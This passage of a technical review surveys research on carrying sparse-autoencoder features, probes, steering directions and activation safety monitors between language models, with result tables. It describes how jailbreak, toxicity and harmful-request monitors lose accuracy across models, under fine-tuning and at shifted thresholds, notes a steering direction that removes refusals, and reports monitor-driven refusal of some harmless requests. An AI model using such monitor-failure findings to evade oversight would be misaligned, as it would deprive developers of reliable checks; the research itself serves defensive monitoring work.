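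Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs. This is the average similarity of matched features, so it doesn't determine how many pairs would pass a given threshold. With an average of 0.80, all pairs would pass a threshold of 0.7 if each had a similarity of 0.8, but only half would pass if half had a similarity of 1 and the rest 0.6.

The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can point in the same direction but never be active together, or point in perpendicular directions but always be active together. For ReLU SAEs on the image model CLIP, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.53 for decoder directions and an average correlation of 0.42 between activations. Some measures, including those in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*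 (2026), ignore the sign of the cosine. In the plane example, they would give a perfect match between decoder vectors because every direction in B is the opposite of one in A.

Finally, *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that some studies change the starting weights and others the order of the training data. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the data order fixed, which probably makes their dictionaries easier to match.

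### Naming a feature or a subspace

Suppose an alarm in the plane example sounds when a₁ is above 1. It sounds for the first two activations in the table but not the third. No single feature in B can replace a₁, because b₁ is active on all three, b₂ only on the third and b₃ only on the first.

The rule "the first coordinate is above 0.5" gives the same three answers and can be written for either dictionary. In B, the first coordinate is 0.5b₁ − b₂ + 0.5b₃, where the symbols now stand for how active the features are. Adding the vectors b₁ and b₃ rebuilds the steering direction (1, 0). A specification that uses a direction within a shared subspace can therefore still work after a change of dictionary, even when one that names a single feature does not.

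Specifying only the subspace is usually too vague. An alarm for any large activation in the plane would go off for all three points, and an alarm for any activity in a 450-dimensional region would be almost useless. The specification must also include the direction or boundary that matters within the subspace.

Even when sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds share a subspace, their matched features can still affect the model's output differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed one feature's contribution from a vision model's activations and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the feature's match from another seed. A match passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matches passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. In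 the worst case, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder similarities were both above 0.7.

Li also tried to reproduce the effect with a weighted combination of all the features in the second dictionary. In each setting, this worked for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weaker matches. The plane example suggests that this is because the two dictionaries cover the same plane but divide its activations differently. At (1, 1.73), removing a₁ subtracts (2, 0), but the only active feature in B is b₁, and no multiple of b₁ equals (2, 0).

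If a specification has to name one feature, developers can train several dictionaries and choose a feature that keeps reappearing. Li found a further check that takes little compute: comparing what the two features add to the activations at the layer itself. This predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of pairs. Alternatively, developers can skip the second dictionary. A feature's encoder is already a simple probe, so with a map from the receiving network's activations back to the source's, they can apply the original feature directly. The result then depends on the quality of the map rather than on which features a new SAE learns.

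## Carrying probes and steering directions from one model to another

A map between two models can carry a single direction as well as a whole activation, but the right formula depends on whether the direction is used for probing or steering. A probe and a steering direction that are the same vector in the source model may have to become different vectors in the receiving model.

### One rule for steering, another for probing

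Suppose researchers have fitted an affine map in each direction between a source activation h and the receiving activation t for the same input:

$$t \approx Fh + p, \qquad h \approx Rt + q.$$

A steering direction δ is a displacement, which moves h to h + δ. The forward map turns this into a displacement of

$$\big(F(h+\delta)+p\big)-\big(Fh+p\big)=F\delta.$$

The offset p cancels, so the steering direction for the receiving model is Fδ.

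A probe w is a scoring function, which turns an activation into the number w·h. As in the first section, it applies to a receiving activation converted back to the source's coordinates:

$$w\cdot h \approx w\cdot(Rt+q) = (R^\top w)\cdot t + w\cdot q.$$

The new probe is Rᵀw, the transpose of the reverse matrix times the old probe. The constant w·q shifts every score by the same amount, so it matters only when scores are compared with a fixed threshold, as in a safety monitor.

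For example, suppose the receiving model's activations are the source model's with the second coordinate multiplied by 10. The direction (1, 1) becomes (1, 10) as a steering direction but (1, 0.1) as a probe, and these are about 79 degrees apart. The table shows the result of applying each version of the probe to two inputs.

| Source activation | Source score | Receiving activation | Score with (1, 0.1) | Score with (1, 10) |
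|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 6 | (5, 10) | 6 | 105 |
| (1, 4) | 5 | (1, 40) | 5 | 401 |

For a probe, the probe rule reproduces the original scores, while the steering rule reverses the ranking. Using the probe rule to carry over a steering direction also fails, because adding (1, 0.1) to a receiving activation is equivalent to adding (1, 0.01) in the source, which leaves out nearly all of the intended change along the second axis.

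The steering rule and the probe rule give the same result for an orthogonal map, because its inverse is its transpose. If R = F⁻¹ = Fᵀ, then Rᵀ = F. Under the 53-degree rotation from the first section, for example, both rules take (1, 1) to (−0.2, 1.4). An experiment that uses only orthogonal maps can't reveal that someone has applied the wrong rule. For other maps, the steering rule multiplies by the stretch along each axis and the probe rule divides by it, so the results diverge as the stretches become more unequal.

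### Between small and large models of one family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used both rules to move tools between models of different sizes. The pairs were Pythia-70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma-2 2B and 9B. For each pair, they used web text to train two affine maps, one from the smaller model to the larger and one from the larger to the smaller. They trained the maps to match activations and to invert each other.

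Mapping the smaller model's representations into Gemma-2 9B's space and back raised the smaller model's prediction loss by less than 1%. The reverse round trip raised Gemma-2 9B's loss by 13%, which suggests that the smaller model's layer cannot hold all the information in the larger model's layer.

Moving a whole SAE takes both rules, because its encoder vectors work as probes and its decoder vectors as steering directions. With the notation of the earlier sections, the SAE for the larger model has

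$$e_i' = R^\top e_i, \qquad b_i' = b_i + e_i\cdot q, \qquad d_i' = F d_i, \qquad c' = Fc+p.$$

Transferring the SAE this way is the same as mapping an activation down to the smaller model, applying the old SAE and mapping the reconstruction back up. The SAE explained 83% of the variance on Pythia-70M but 48% after transfer to Pythia-160M. The figure fell from 89% to 61% for GPT-2 and from 79% to 58% for Gemma, partly because the transferred directions span no more dimensions than the smaller model has. The transferred SAE was more useful as a starting point for further training. On Pythia-160M, it reached about 90% of variance explained with 30–50% less compute than an SAE trained from scratch, even counting the compute used for the maps.

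Chen and colleagues trained a linear probe on Pythia-70M and applied it to Pythia-160M's activations after mapping them into Pythia-70M's activation space. On average across eight datasets, it was about as accurate as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. They also tried probes that use between 1 and 50 SAE features. Without retraining, these mostly beat chance but did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining the classifier on the same transferred features largely fixed this, so the features still contained the information, but the original weights no longer fit them.

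For steering, Chen and colleagues tried to make the Gemma models answer English prompts in another language. Their steering direction was the average activation on text in that language minus the average activation on English text. They set its strength using the receiving model's activations on such text, so the transfer still needed some new data. The table shows the percentage of responses in the intended language, which was at most 1% without steering.

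| Language | 2B, own direction | 2B, direction from 9B | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Most directions kept either nearly all of their effect or nearly none. From 9B to 2B, six of the 20 languages kept more than 80% of the effect and nine kept less than 20%, so an average over all 20 would describe few of them. The six were German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, and transfer generally worked better for languages that were more common in the web text. The failures may therefore reflect how little Czech or Hungarian text the maps were trained on, rather than a difference between the models. For French, the transferred direction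 worked but the receiving model's own direction failed, which is another problem with comparing the two.

Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed those directions at the end of a chat prompt, after special markers that the web text did not contain.

GPT-2's SAE features showed a similar split. To separate structure from meaning, a language model rewrote sentences with the same grammar but different content. Features that stayed active across all the versions, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features that depended on the content tended to transfer either very well or badly.

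Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map relates the activations of any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They tested this mainly by steering Gemma-2 9B with directions from Gemma-2 2B. One direction, the difference between average activations on harmless and harmful requests, can stop a model from refusing. The transferred direction reduced refusals about as much as the larger model's own. On a set of multiple-choice tasks, the two directions also changed the model's preference between answers similarly.

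Their formula for the carried direction is Fδ + p, although the derivation above shows that the offset p should cancel. A large offset would pull every carried direction towards p. The steering still worked, so p may have been small compared with Fδ.

Bello and colleagues also fitted a linear map between the two models' SAE decoder matrices. They considered the error low and took it as strong evidence that the features are linearly related, but it does not support this. The error was about 114, measured as the square root of the summed squared entries. If each of the 16,384 decoder vectors has length 1, as is usual, the target matrix has a size of 128 by the same measure, and a least-squares fit from 3,584 unrelated columns would leave an error of about 113. The steering results are better evidence for the hypothesis, though only for one model family. Bello and colleagues leave open whether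 a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion.

### Probing and steering across three families

Chen and colleagues tested probes and steering on different pairs of models, so their results can't show which transfers better. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) made that comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using a layer about 44% of the way through each model. The concepts were truthfulness, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and sentiment, using positive and negative Yelp reviews.

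They first compared directions within each model. The simplest way to get a direction from labelled examples is the mean difference, Δμ, which is the average activation of one class minus that of the other. Another is the Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance within the classes. It gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. Each behaves differently under a change of coordinates. If an invertible matrix F relates two models exactly, the mean difference becomes FΔμ and the covariance becomes FΣFᵀ, so the discriminant becomes

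$$(F\Sigma F^\top)^{-1}F\Delta\mu = (F^{-1})^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

The mean difference follows the steering rule and the discriminant follows the probe rule.

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions of the form (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, which range from Σ⁻¹Δμ at λ = 0 towards the direction of the mean difference, Δμ, as λ grows. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so they scaled each direction to change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same small amount.

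The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. In Gemma, the mean difference was a poor probe, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63, but it still steered the model. How well a direction works as a probe is therefore a poor predictor of how well it steers, even within the original model.

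To carry the directions across, Sadeghi and Becker fitted the forward and reverse maps separately on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia. They used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The maps never saw the concept labels. For probes, they measured the share of above-chance AUROC that survived:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC of carried probe}-0.5}{\text{AUROC of receiving model's own probe}-0.5}.$$

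For example, if the receiving model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the carried probe has 0.90, they are 0.46 and 0.40 above chance, so the share is 0.40/0.46, or 87%. For steering, the share is the effect of the carried mean difference divided by the effect of the receiving model's own mean difference. The effect is the change in the receiving model's preference for the true answer over the best false one, or for positive over negative words.

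| Source and receiving model | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

After transfer to another model, probes retained 81–91% of their above-chance AUROC, and steering directions retained 44–93% of their effect. Probes retained a larger share than steering directions in 11 of the 12 cases.

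Transfers involving Gemma worked much worse with the wrong rule. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma with the steering rule, the share fell from 86–91% to between −10% and 17%. When they carried mean differences out of Gemma with the probe rule, the steering effect fell from 62–81% to between −13% and 7%. The steering rule was better for steering in all 12 cases.

An orthogonal map carried probes about as well as the probe rule in ten cases. The exceptions were the sentiment probes carried into Gemma, which kept 57% and 76% with the orthogonal map, compared with 86% and 91% with the probe rule. Sadeghi and Becker did not try steering with the orthogonal map.

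### How firm the difference is

Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to count a share of at least 80% as strong and one below 50% as weak. Most of the steering results fell in between, so nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive. In one case (truthfulness from Llama to Gemma), the probe transferred but steering did not, and in two sentiment cases both transferred. The researchers therefore describe a tendency rather than a clear result. The cases also overlap, because they all come from the same three models, so 11 out of 12 is much weaker evidence than 11 independent successes.

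AUROC also understates how much the carried probes lose. When AUROC is near its maximum, a probe can lose a third of the separation between the classes and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation itself, in standard deviations, and found that carried probes kept 65–79% of it. That was still more than the share kept for steering in nine of the 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness.

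The maps also fitted the concept texts poorly, with an R² of 0.13 to 0.47 on the truthfulness and sentiment texts, compared with 0.48 to 0.70 on fresh neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that some of the steering loss may come from the maps rather than the models.

A poor fit should hurt steering directions more than probes. With one neuron per model, the forward slope times the reverse slope equals the squared correlation between the neurons. If that is 0.3, a displacement mapped forward and back shrinks to 30% of its length. With many dimensions, some directions shrink more than others, so a carried steering direction rotates towards the directions the map predicts well, and rescaling does not correct this. Probes are affected less, because least squares makes Rᵀw the best linear prediction of the old probe's score from the receiving activations. A least-squares steering direction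 has no similar guarantee, although the ridge penalty and the change from neutral text to concept text weaken the guarantee for probes.

A carried direction can work without being similar to the receiving model's own, so low similarity doesn't show that the transfer failed. The two sentiment directions carried into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean difference, yet had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions unrelated to sentiment.

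A repeat of the comparison used a concept that depends on the model: whether it can answer a factual question correctly. Carried probes kept 89–96% of their above-chance AUROC. Carried steering directions, which make a model more likely to say it does not know, kept 30–79% of their effect on uncertain errors. The models agreed only moderately on which questions they could not answer, so a specification about what "the model" knows refers to different questions when carried to another model, even if the map is good.

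### How close the maps are to rotations

If the true map were nearly a rotation, the choice of rule would hardly matter. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence that the map is nearly a rotation within some model families. Their method, Emb2Emb, fits a linear map from the source model's readout vectors, one per token, to the receiving model's readout vectors for the same tokens, without using either model's activations. It then applies this map to steering directions. Lee and colleagues used it to move directions for behaviours such as refusal, sycophancy and survival instinct from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. In most cases, changing the strength of a carried direction had much the same effect as changing the strength of the receiving model's own direction.

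This is surprising because readout vectors are scoring functions. If two models give the same scores and t = Gh, each readout vector u becomes (G⁻¹)ᵀu, as under the probe rule. Emb2Emb therefore seems to apply the probe rule to steering directions, which should fail unless G is close to a scaled orthogonal matrix. Lee and colleagues' other measurements are consistent with G having this form. Within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, the cosine similarities between tokens' readout vectors were highly correlated across models, as they would be after a rotation. The similarities matched less closely across models in the Gemma 2 family, which they did not steer.

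Other experiments also favour orthogonal maps for steering. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) compares directions translated from a reference space with directions computed in the receiving model. An orthogonal map preserved much of the steering effect, while linear regression gave weaker and less consistent results. This is consistent with regression shrinking directions unevenly, which a rotation does not do. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that a rotation approximately aligns language and vision models. It fits an orthogonal map on some shared concepts and uses it to steer models towards others that were left out of the fit. But Gemma's results in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment show that a rotation is not always accurate enough, at least for probes.

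Layer depth also matters, more for some uses than for others. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) tested whether the receiving model's readout could generate answers from activations mapped linearly between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and found that this worked only near the top of the residual stream. Generating answers requires the map to preserve much more information than a probe needs to compute a single score, which may be why probes transferred successfully between the middle layers of similar models.

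### Reading a larger model through a smaller one

A natural language autoencoder is a much more complicated tool for interpreting activations than a direction. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer that describes an activation in words and a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from the description. Training one takes a lot of compute. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained one for Qwen3-1.7B and tested whether affine maps could make it work for larger Qwen3 models.

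Vitenko first used it to make a steering direction. At 35 points where the model was about to output doubts about its reasoning, Vitenko edited the descriptions to predict the next step instead, then averaged the resulting changes in the rebuilt activations. Adding this direction at paragraph breaks made the model's reasoning shorter.

The forward map carried the direction to models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. On 400 mathematics questions, the transferred direction reduced generated tokens by 30–35%, about the same as in the original model, and lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer. However, Vitenko had to tune the steering strength for each model, and on competition problems accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points in every model, including the original.

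The verbalizer and reconstructor transferred less well. To read a larger model's activation, Vitenko mapped it down to the small model's space, had the verbalizer describe it and the reconstructor rebuild it, and mapped the result back up. The table shows the variance explained after scaling all activations to the same length. The variance explained on the small model's own activations was 0.632.

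| What Vitenko tried to rebuild the larger model's activation from | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own activation, mapped down, described in words and mapped back up | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| Its own activation, mapped down and back up without the description | 0.584 | 0.686 |
| The small model's activation for the same text, described in words and mapped up | 0.318 | 0.374 |
| Descriptions of other activations | −0.612 | −0.613 |

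The maps alone lose some information, but putting the activation into words loses more. The third row is more worrying, because describing the small model's activation for the same text worked almost as well as describing the larger model's. This means that most of the information in the descriptions is shared by both models, and it is probably about the text they have just processed.

Vitenko checked this at about 964 points where the two models differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. Differences between the descriptions tracked these differences in behaviour only weakly, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B model. This suggests that the descriptions missed much of what was specific to the larger model. Scoring the mapped activations against the steering direction, without using descriptions, gave correlations of 0.38 and 0.17, respectively.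 Someone who used the small model's verbalizer to look for new behaviour in a larger model could get a fluent and mostly accurate description that left the new behaviour out.

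## Reusing a monitor on a new model without new labels

Some probes are used as monitors, which raise an alarm while a model is in use. Researchers have tested these probes across models more thoroughly than other specifications, because labelled test sets can show whether a monitor still works on a new model. Reusing a monitor is also practical, because training a new one means collecting labelled examples of, say, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and running them through every new model.

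### Aligning only the directions that affect the probes

Lee and Kondor start with a set of source-model probes, which they call a bank. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the probes' weights. The probes' scores for an activation h are then Wh plus constants, so moving h along a direction v with Wv = 0 changes none of the scores. Lee and Kondor treat activations that differ only in such directions as a single point and call the resulting space the probe-visible quotient.

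For example, suppose a source activation has three coordinates and the bank has two probes, with weights (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The activations (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −7) both score 2 on the first probe and 3 on the second, so they are the same point in the quotient, with coordinates (2, 1). A map from the receiving model has to predict only those two coordinates.

The procedure for real models has four steps:

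1. Train the probes on the source model, using labels, and stack their weights into W.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of W and keep the directions whose singular values exceed a thousandth of the largest. With these directions as the rows of Q, the quotient coordinates of h are Qh.
3. Run unlabelled text through both models and fit a ridge regression from the receiving model's activations to Qh.
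4. Apply the old probes to the predicted coordinates.

Lee and Kondor prove that if two models' probe banks give the same set of scoring functions on the inputs, the two quotients match exactly, up to an invertible linear map, because a point in a quotient is determined by its scores. Unlike the linear-head theorem, this result doesn't require the models to have the same width or the same outputs. But it assumes that the probes agree across models, and a developer would want to find out whether they do.

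The quotient matters only for probes outside the bank. For a probe already in the bank, discarding the other directions makes no difference, because least squares fits each output separately and leaving some out doesn't change the predictions for the rest. The result is the same as fitting a map to the whole source activation and using the probe rule from the previous section. In Lee and Kondor's experiments, the two methods had identical AUROCs for these probes.

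### From Qwen to Mistral

Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B, five for the properties in the table and six for narrower kinds of harm. They fitted the maps on about 21,000 different texts without any labels from the receiving models. The last column is a control in which the receiving model has Qwen's architecture but random weights.

| Monitor | Qwen-7B (source) | Qwen-3B | Qwen-14B | Mistral-7B | Random weights |
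|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Most of the monitors lost little performance when reused on a new model. On Mistral, the transferred toxicity monitor did slightly better than a probe trained on 500 labelled examples, which had an AUROC of 0.912. The jailbreaking monitor, however, lost most of its ability to tell the classes apart.

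Some of these tasks hardly need activations. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 0.981 for jailbreaking, far above the monitor carried to Mistral, and 0.874 for moderation. Every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the classifier's 50 most predictive words. When Lee and Kondor balanced the vocabulary of the two classes, the word classifier fell to 0.828 for jailbreaking, still above the monitor carried to Qwen-3B, which fell to 0.778. Activations helped more with toxicity on the balanced test (0.852 against 0.706) and with sentiment.

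AUROC on Mistral also depended on the choice of layers, ranging from 0.59 to 0.93 across 16 pairs of layers when averaged over the five monitors. The best pairs used Qwen's last layer, whereas the table uses layers three-quarters of the way through each model. Picking the best pair for a new model would require labels.

The transferred monitors could also make a model's answers safer. Lee and Kondor generated eight answers to each prompt and used the monitors to pick the least risky. The share of harmful requests that got a substantive answer fell from 39.5% to 19.8% for Qwen-3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% for Mistral. Refusals of harmless requests rose from almost none to 5–6%.

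### The text used to fit the map

The map depends heavily on the texts used to fit it. Lee and Kondor fitted maps from Qwen-3B to Qwen-7B on different text collections and measured the AUROC of the transferred monitors.

| Text used for the map | Toxicity | Jailbreaking | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.596 | 0.523 | 0.966 |
| ToxicChat (user requests, some toxic) | 0.902 | 0.941 | 0.871 |
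| All the datasets together | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

Film reviews vary in sentiment but contain few toxic requests and probably no jailbreaks. If the source model's toxicity score is nearly constant across the texts, the best least-squares prediction of that score is nearly constant too, so the map learns almost nothing about toxicity.

The method therefore needs no labels, but it does need text containing the things the monitor should detect. This is a problem for new kinds of attack, which nobody can include in advance. Developers can at least check the map on known attacks by running fresh examples through both models and comparing the old monitor's scores with the carried monitor's. This check needs no labels either.

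The map also needs a lot of text. Average AUROC over the five monitors was 0.734 with 100 texts, 0.755 with 5,000 and 0.843 with 20,000. Orthogonal maps, which did well with few anchors in Maiorca and colleagues' experiments, levelled off at about 0.75 here.

### The in-span fraction

Lee and Kondor propose a warning sign for new probes, the in-span fraction. It is the share of a probe's squared length that lies in the directions covered by the bank:

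$$\text{ISF}(w) = \frac{\lVert Qw\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

In the three-coordinate example, a new probe with weights (0, 0.6, 0.8) has an in-span fraction of 0.36. The quotient keeps only the 0.6, so the carried probe does not use the third coordinate, which had the largest weight.

The difference between quotient and full alignment was clearest on artificial data, where two models shared eight underlying variables and the bank covered five directions among them. For a probe outside those directions, full alignment gave 99% accuracy and the quotient gave 52%, about the same as guessing. Real probes showed a similar pattern. When sentiment was left out of the bank, the sentiment probe's in-span fraction was 0.001. Full alignment still transferred it to Mistral with an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.490 for the quotient.

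Lee and Kondor see the quotient's failure as an advantage because full alignment gives no indication that a probe lies outside the bank. They measure this risk by the "silent-failure rate", the share of concepts that have an in-span fraction below 0.05 but whose probes full alignment carries to all three receiving models with an AUROC of at least 0.75. Of 21 concepts, five met these criteria with the bank of 11 probes (a rate of 0.238) and eight with a bank of five probes (0.381). Because there are so few concepts, the 95% interval for the first rate is wide, from 0.048 to 0.429.

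The name is misleading, because full alignment transferred these concepts successfully. They lacked a certificate, meaning a reason to expect success before seeing any labels. The underlying worry is reasonable, since a developer without labels could not tell these monitors from ones that had transferred badly. But a rule against using them would have rejected five working monitors.

The jailbreaking monitor on Mistral is a better example of a silent failure. Its probe was in the bank, so its in-span fraction was about 1, but its AUROC was only 0.669. When Lee and Kondor removed the probe from the bank, the fraction fell to 0.170, while the AUROC through the quotient rose to 0.922. The part of the probe that overlapped with the other probes evidently transferred much better than the rest.

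The in-span fraction is calculated from the source model alone, so it could not have predicted that the jailbreaking monitor would work on Qwen-3B but fail on Mistral. Across 18 concepts, a lower fraction was associated with larger losses under the quotient (correlations of 0.72 to 0.83), but there was no reliable relation under full alignment. The fraction therefore mostly predicts the damage that the projection itself does.

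The fraction would be more informative if someone had first used labels to check the bank's monitors on the receiving model. A new probe with a fraction of 1 is a weighted sum of the probes in the bank, so its score would then combine scores already known to work on that model.

### Monitors trained on angles to anchors

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map by training the monitor on relative representations. For each input, they join the activations from all layers into one vector and compute its angle to the corresponding vector for each anchor. Moschella and colleagues used the cosine of the angle instead. The monitor receives one angle per anchor, 300 or 600 in total, so its input is the same size for every model even though the vectors differ in length. Nobody has to match layers between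 models, although layers with larger activations affect the angles more. To use the monitor on a new model, a developer runs the anchors through that model once, without labels.

The tests covered three kinds of task. Some probes predicted which option a model would choose in a multiple-choice question, or which option was correct. Others predicted whether the Llama Guard safety classifier would label the model's response unsafe. A third group used the first 128 tokens of a solution to a maths problem to predict whether the final answer would be right. Bakker and Louizos chose the source model whose probe transferred best among the other source models. The table gives average AUROCs.

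| Task | Ordinary probe trained on the model | Anchored probe trained on the model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
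| Correct solution, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

On average, the carried probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC of anchored probes trained on the receiving model. The share was 99% for predicting the model's choice, 91% for the correct option, 88% for maths and 85% for safety. The share could be much lower on individual datasets, such as the two-option version of TruthfulQA shown in the table, where it was 59%.

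Most of the TruthfulQA loss came from one receiving model, Llama-3.2-3B. Every probe carried to it was near chance, although its own probe worked well. This model was also the least accurate on TruthfulQA, and probes for the correct option generally transferred worse to models that answered fewer questions correctly. Similarly, a probe carried from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion had an AUROC of 0.948 on MMLU, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe, but transfer in the other direction was near chance.

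Bakker and Louizos then tested the probes on model families they had not used as sources or to choose among probes. Probes for the correct option still did well, with average AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.94. Safety probes were less reliable, with AUROCs on Toxic-chat of 0.876 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 for GPT-OSS-20B. AUROCs on BeaverTails were lower still, but only 1–5% of these models' responses were unsafe, or roughly two to ten in a test set of 200.

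The clearest failure was on maths. The probe carried over from other models had an AUROC of 0.524 on GPT-OSS, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS reached 0.785, so the carried probe missed information that was present. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. Bakker and Louizos say this design may have contributed to the failure, but they cannot separate its effect from that of other differences between the models.

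As with the particle-jet classifiers, AUROC understated the loss. Bakker and Louizos found larger losses in recall (the share of positive examples detected) at a 10% false-positive rate, particularly for TruthfulQA and the safety tasks. Even a 10% rate is lenient for a monitor, since it means 100,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

Coverage matters for the anchors, as it does for the text used to fit a map. When both the model and the dataset changed, safety probes had an AUROC of 0.651 going from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and 0.796 going the other way. The new inputs were further from their nearest anchors when going from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat. Developers can measure that distance without labels, so it may be a useful warning that a probe will transfer poorly.

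### Successors trained from the same weights

Bakker and Louizos also swapped ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, without using anchors or a map. The probes performed at chance. The result is different when the new model starts from the old one's weights.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on reasoning written by R1, a larger DeepSeek model. The probes' training prompts came from XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. For example, a safe request might ask how to kill a Python process, and an unsafe one how to kill a person.

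The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors. But the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompt types left out of training, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

Tsatsos also calculated how much a rotation should reduce the old probe's separation of the classes. If each class is a round Gaussian cloud of the same size and only the direction between the clouds rotates by θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation that the successor's own probe would get. This predicts 82–86% for the distilled models, but the measured fractions were 88–98%. They were probably higher because part of the rotation was in directions that have no weight in the probe, which are the same directions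 that Lee and Kondor's quotient discards.

AUROC remained stable, but the threshold did not transfer reliably to the distilled models. OR-Bench includes harmless requests that sound harmful. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of these on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models. Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets, even on the base models. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

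### Which updates break a monitor

Developers also change models after release. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen monitors on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after quantization and after fine-tuning with LoRA or QLoRA. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights, and QLoRA does the same on a quantized model.

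Quantization rarely did much harm to monitors across 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more for 1.9% of monitors after quantization, compared with 43% after LoRA and 54% after QLoRA. It fell below 0.70 for about 14% of monitors after fine-tuning, but for none after quantization alone. The combinations overlap heavily, so 2,520 overstates the amount of independent evidence, but the gap between quantization and fine-tuning is very large.

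The damage also depended on what the monitor detected. The changes in the next table are medians over all updates, including quantization.

| Monitor | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Lost at least 0.05 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21% |
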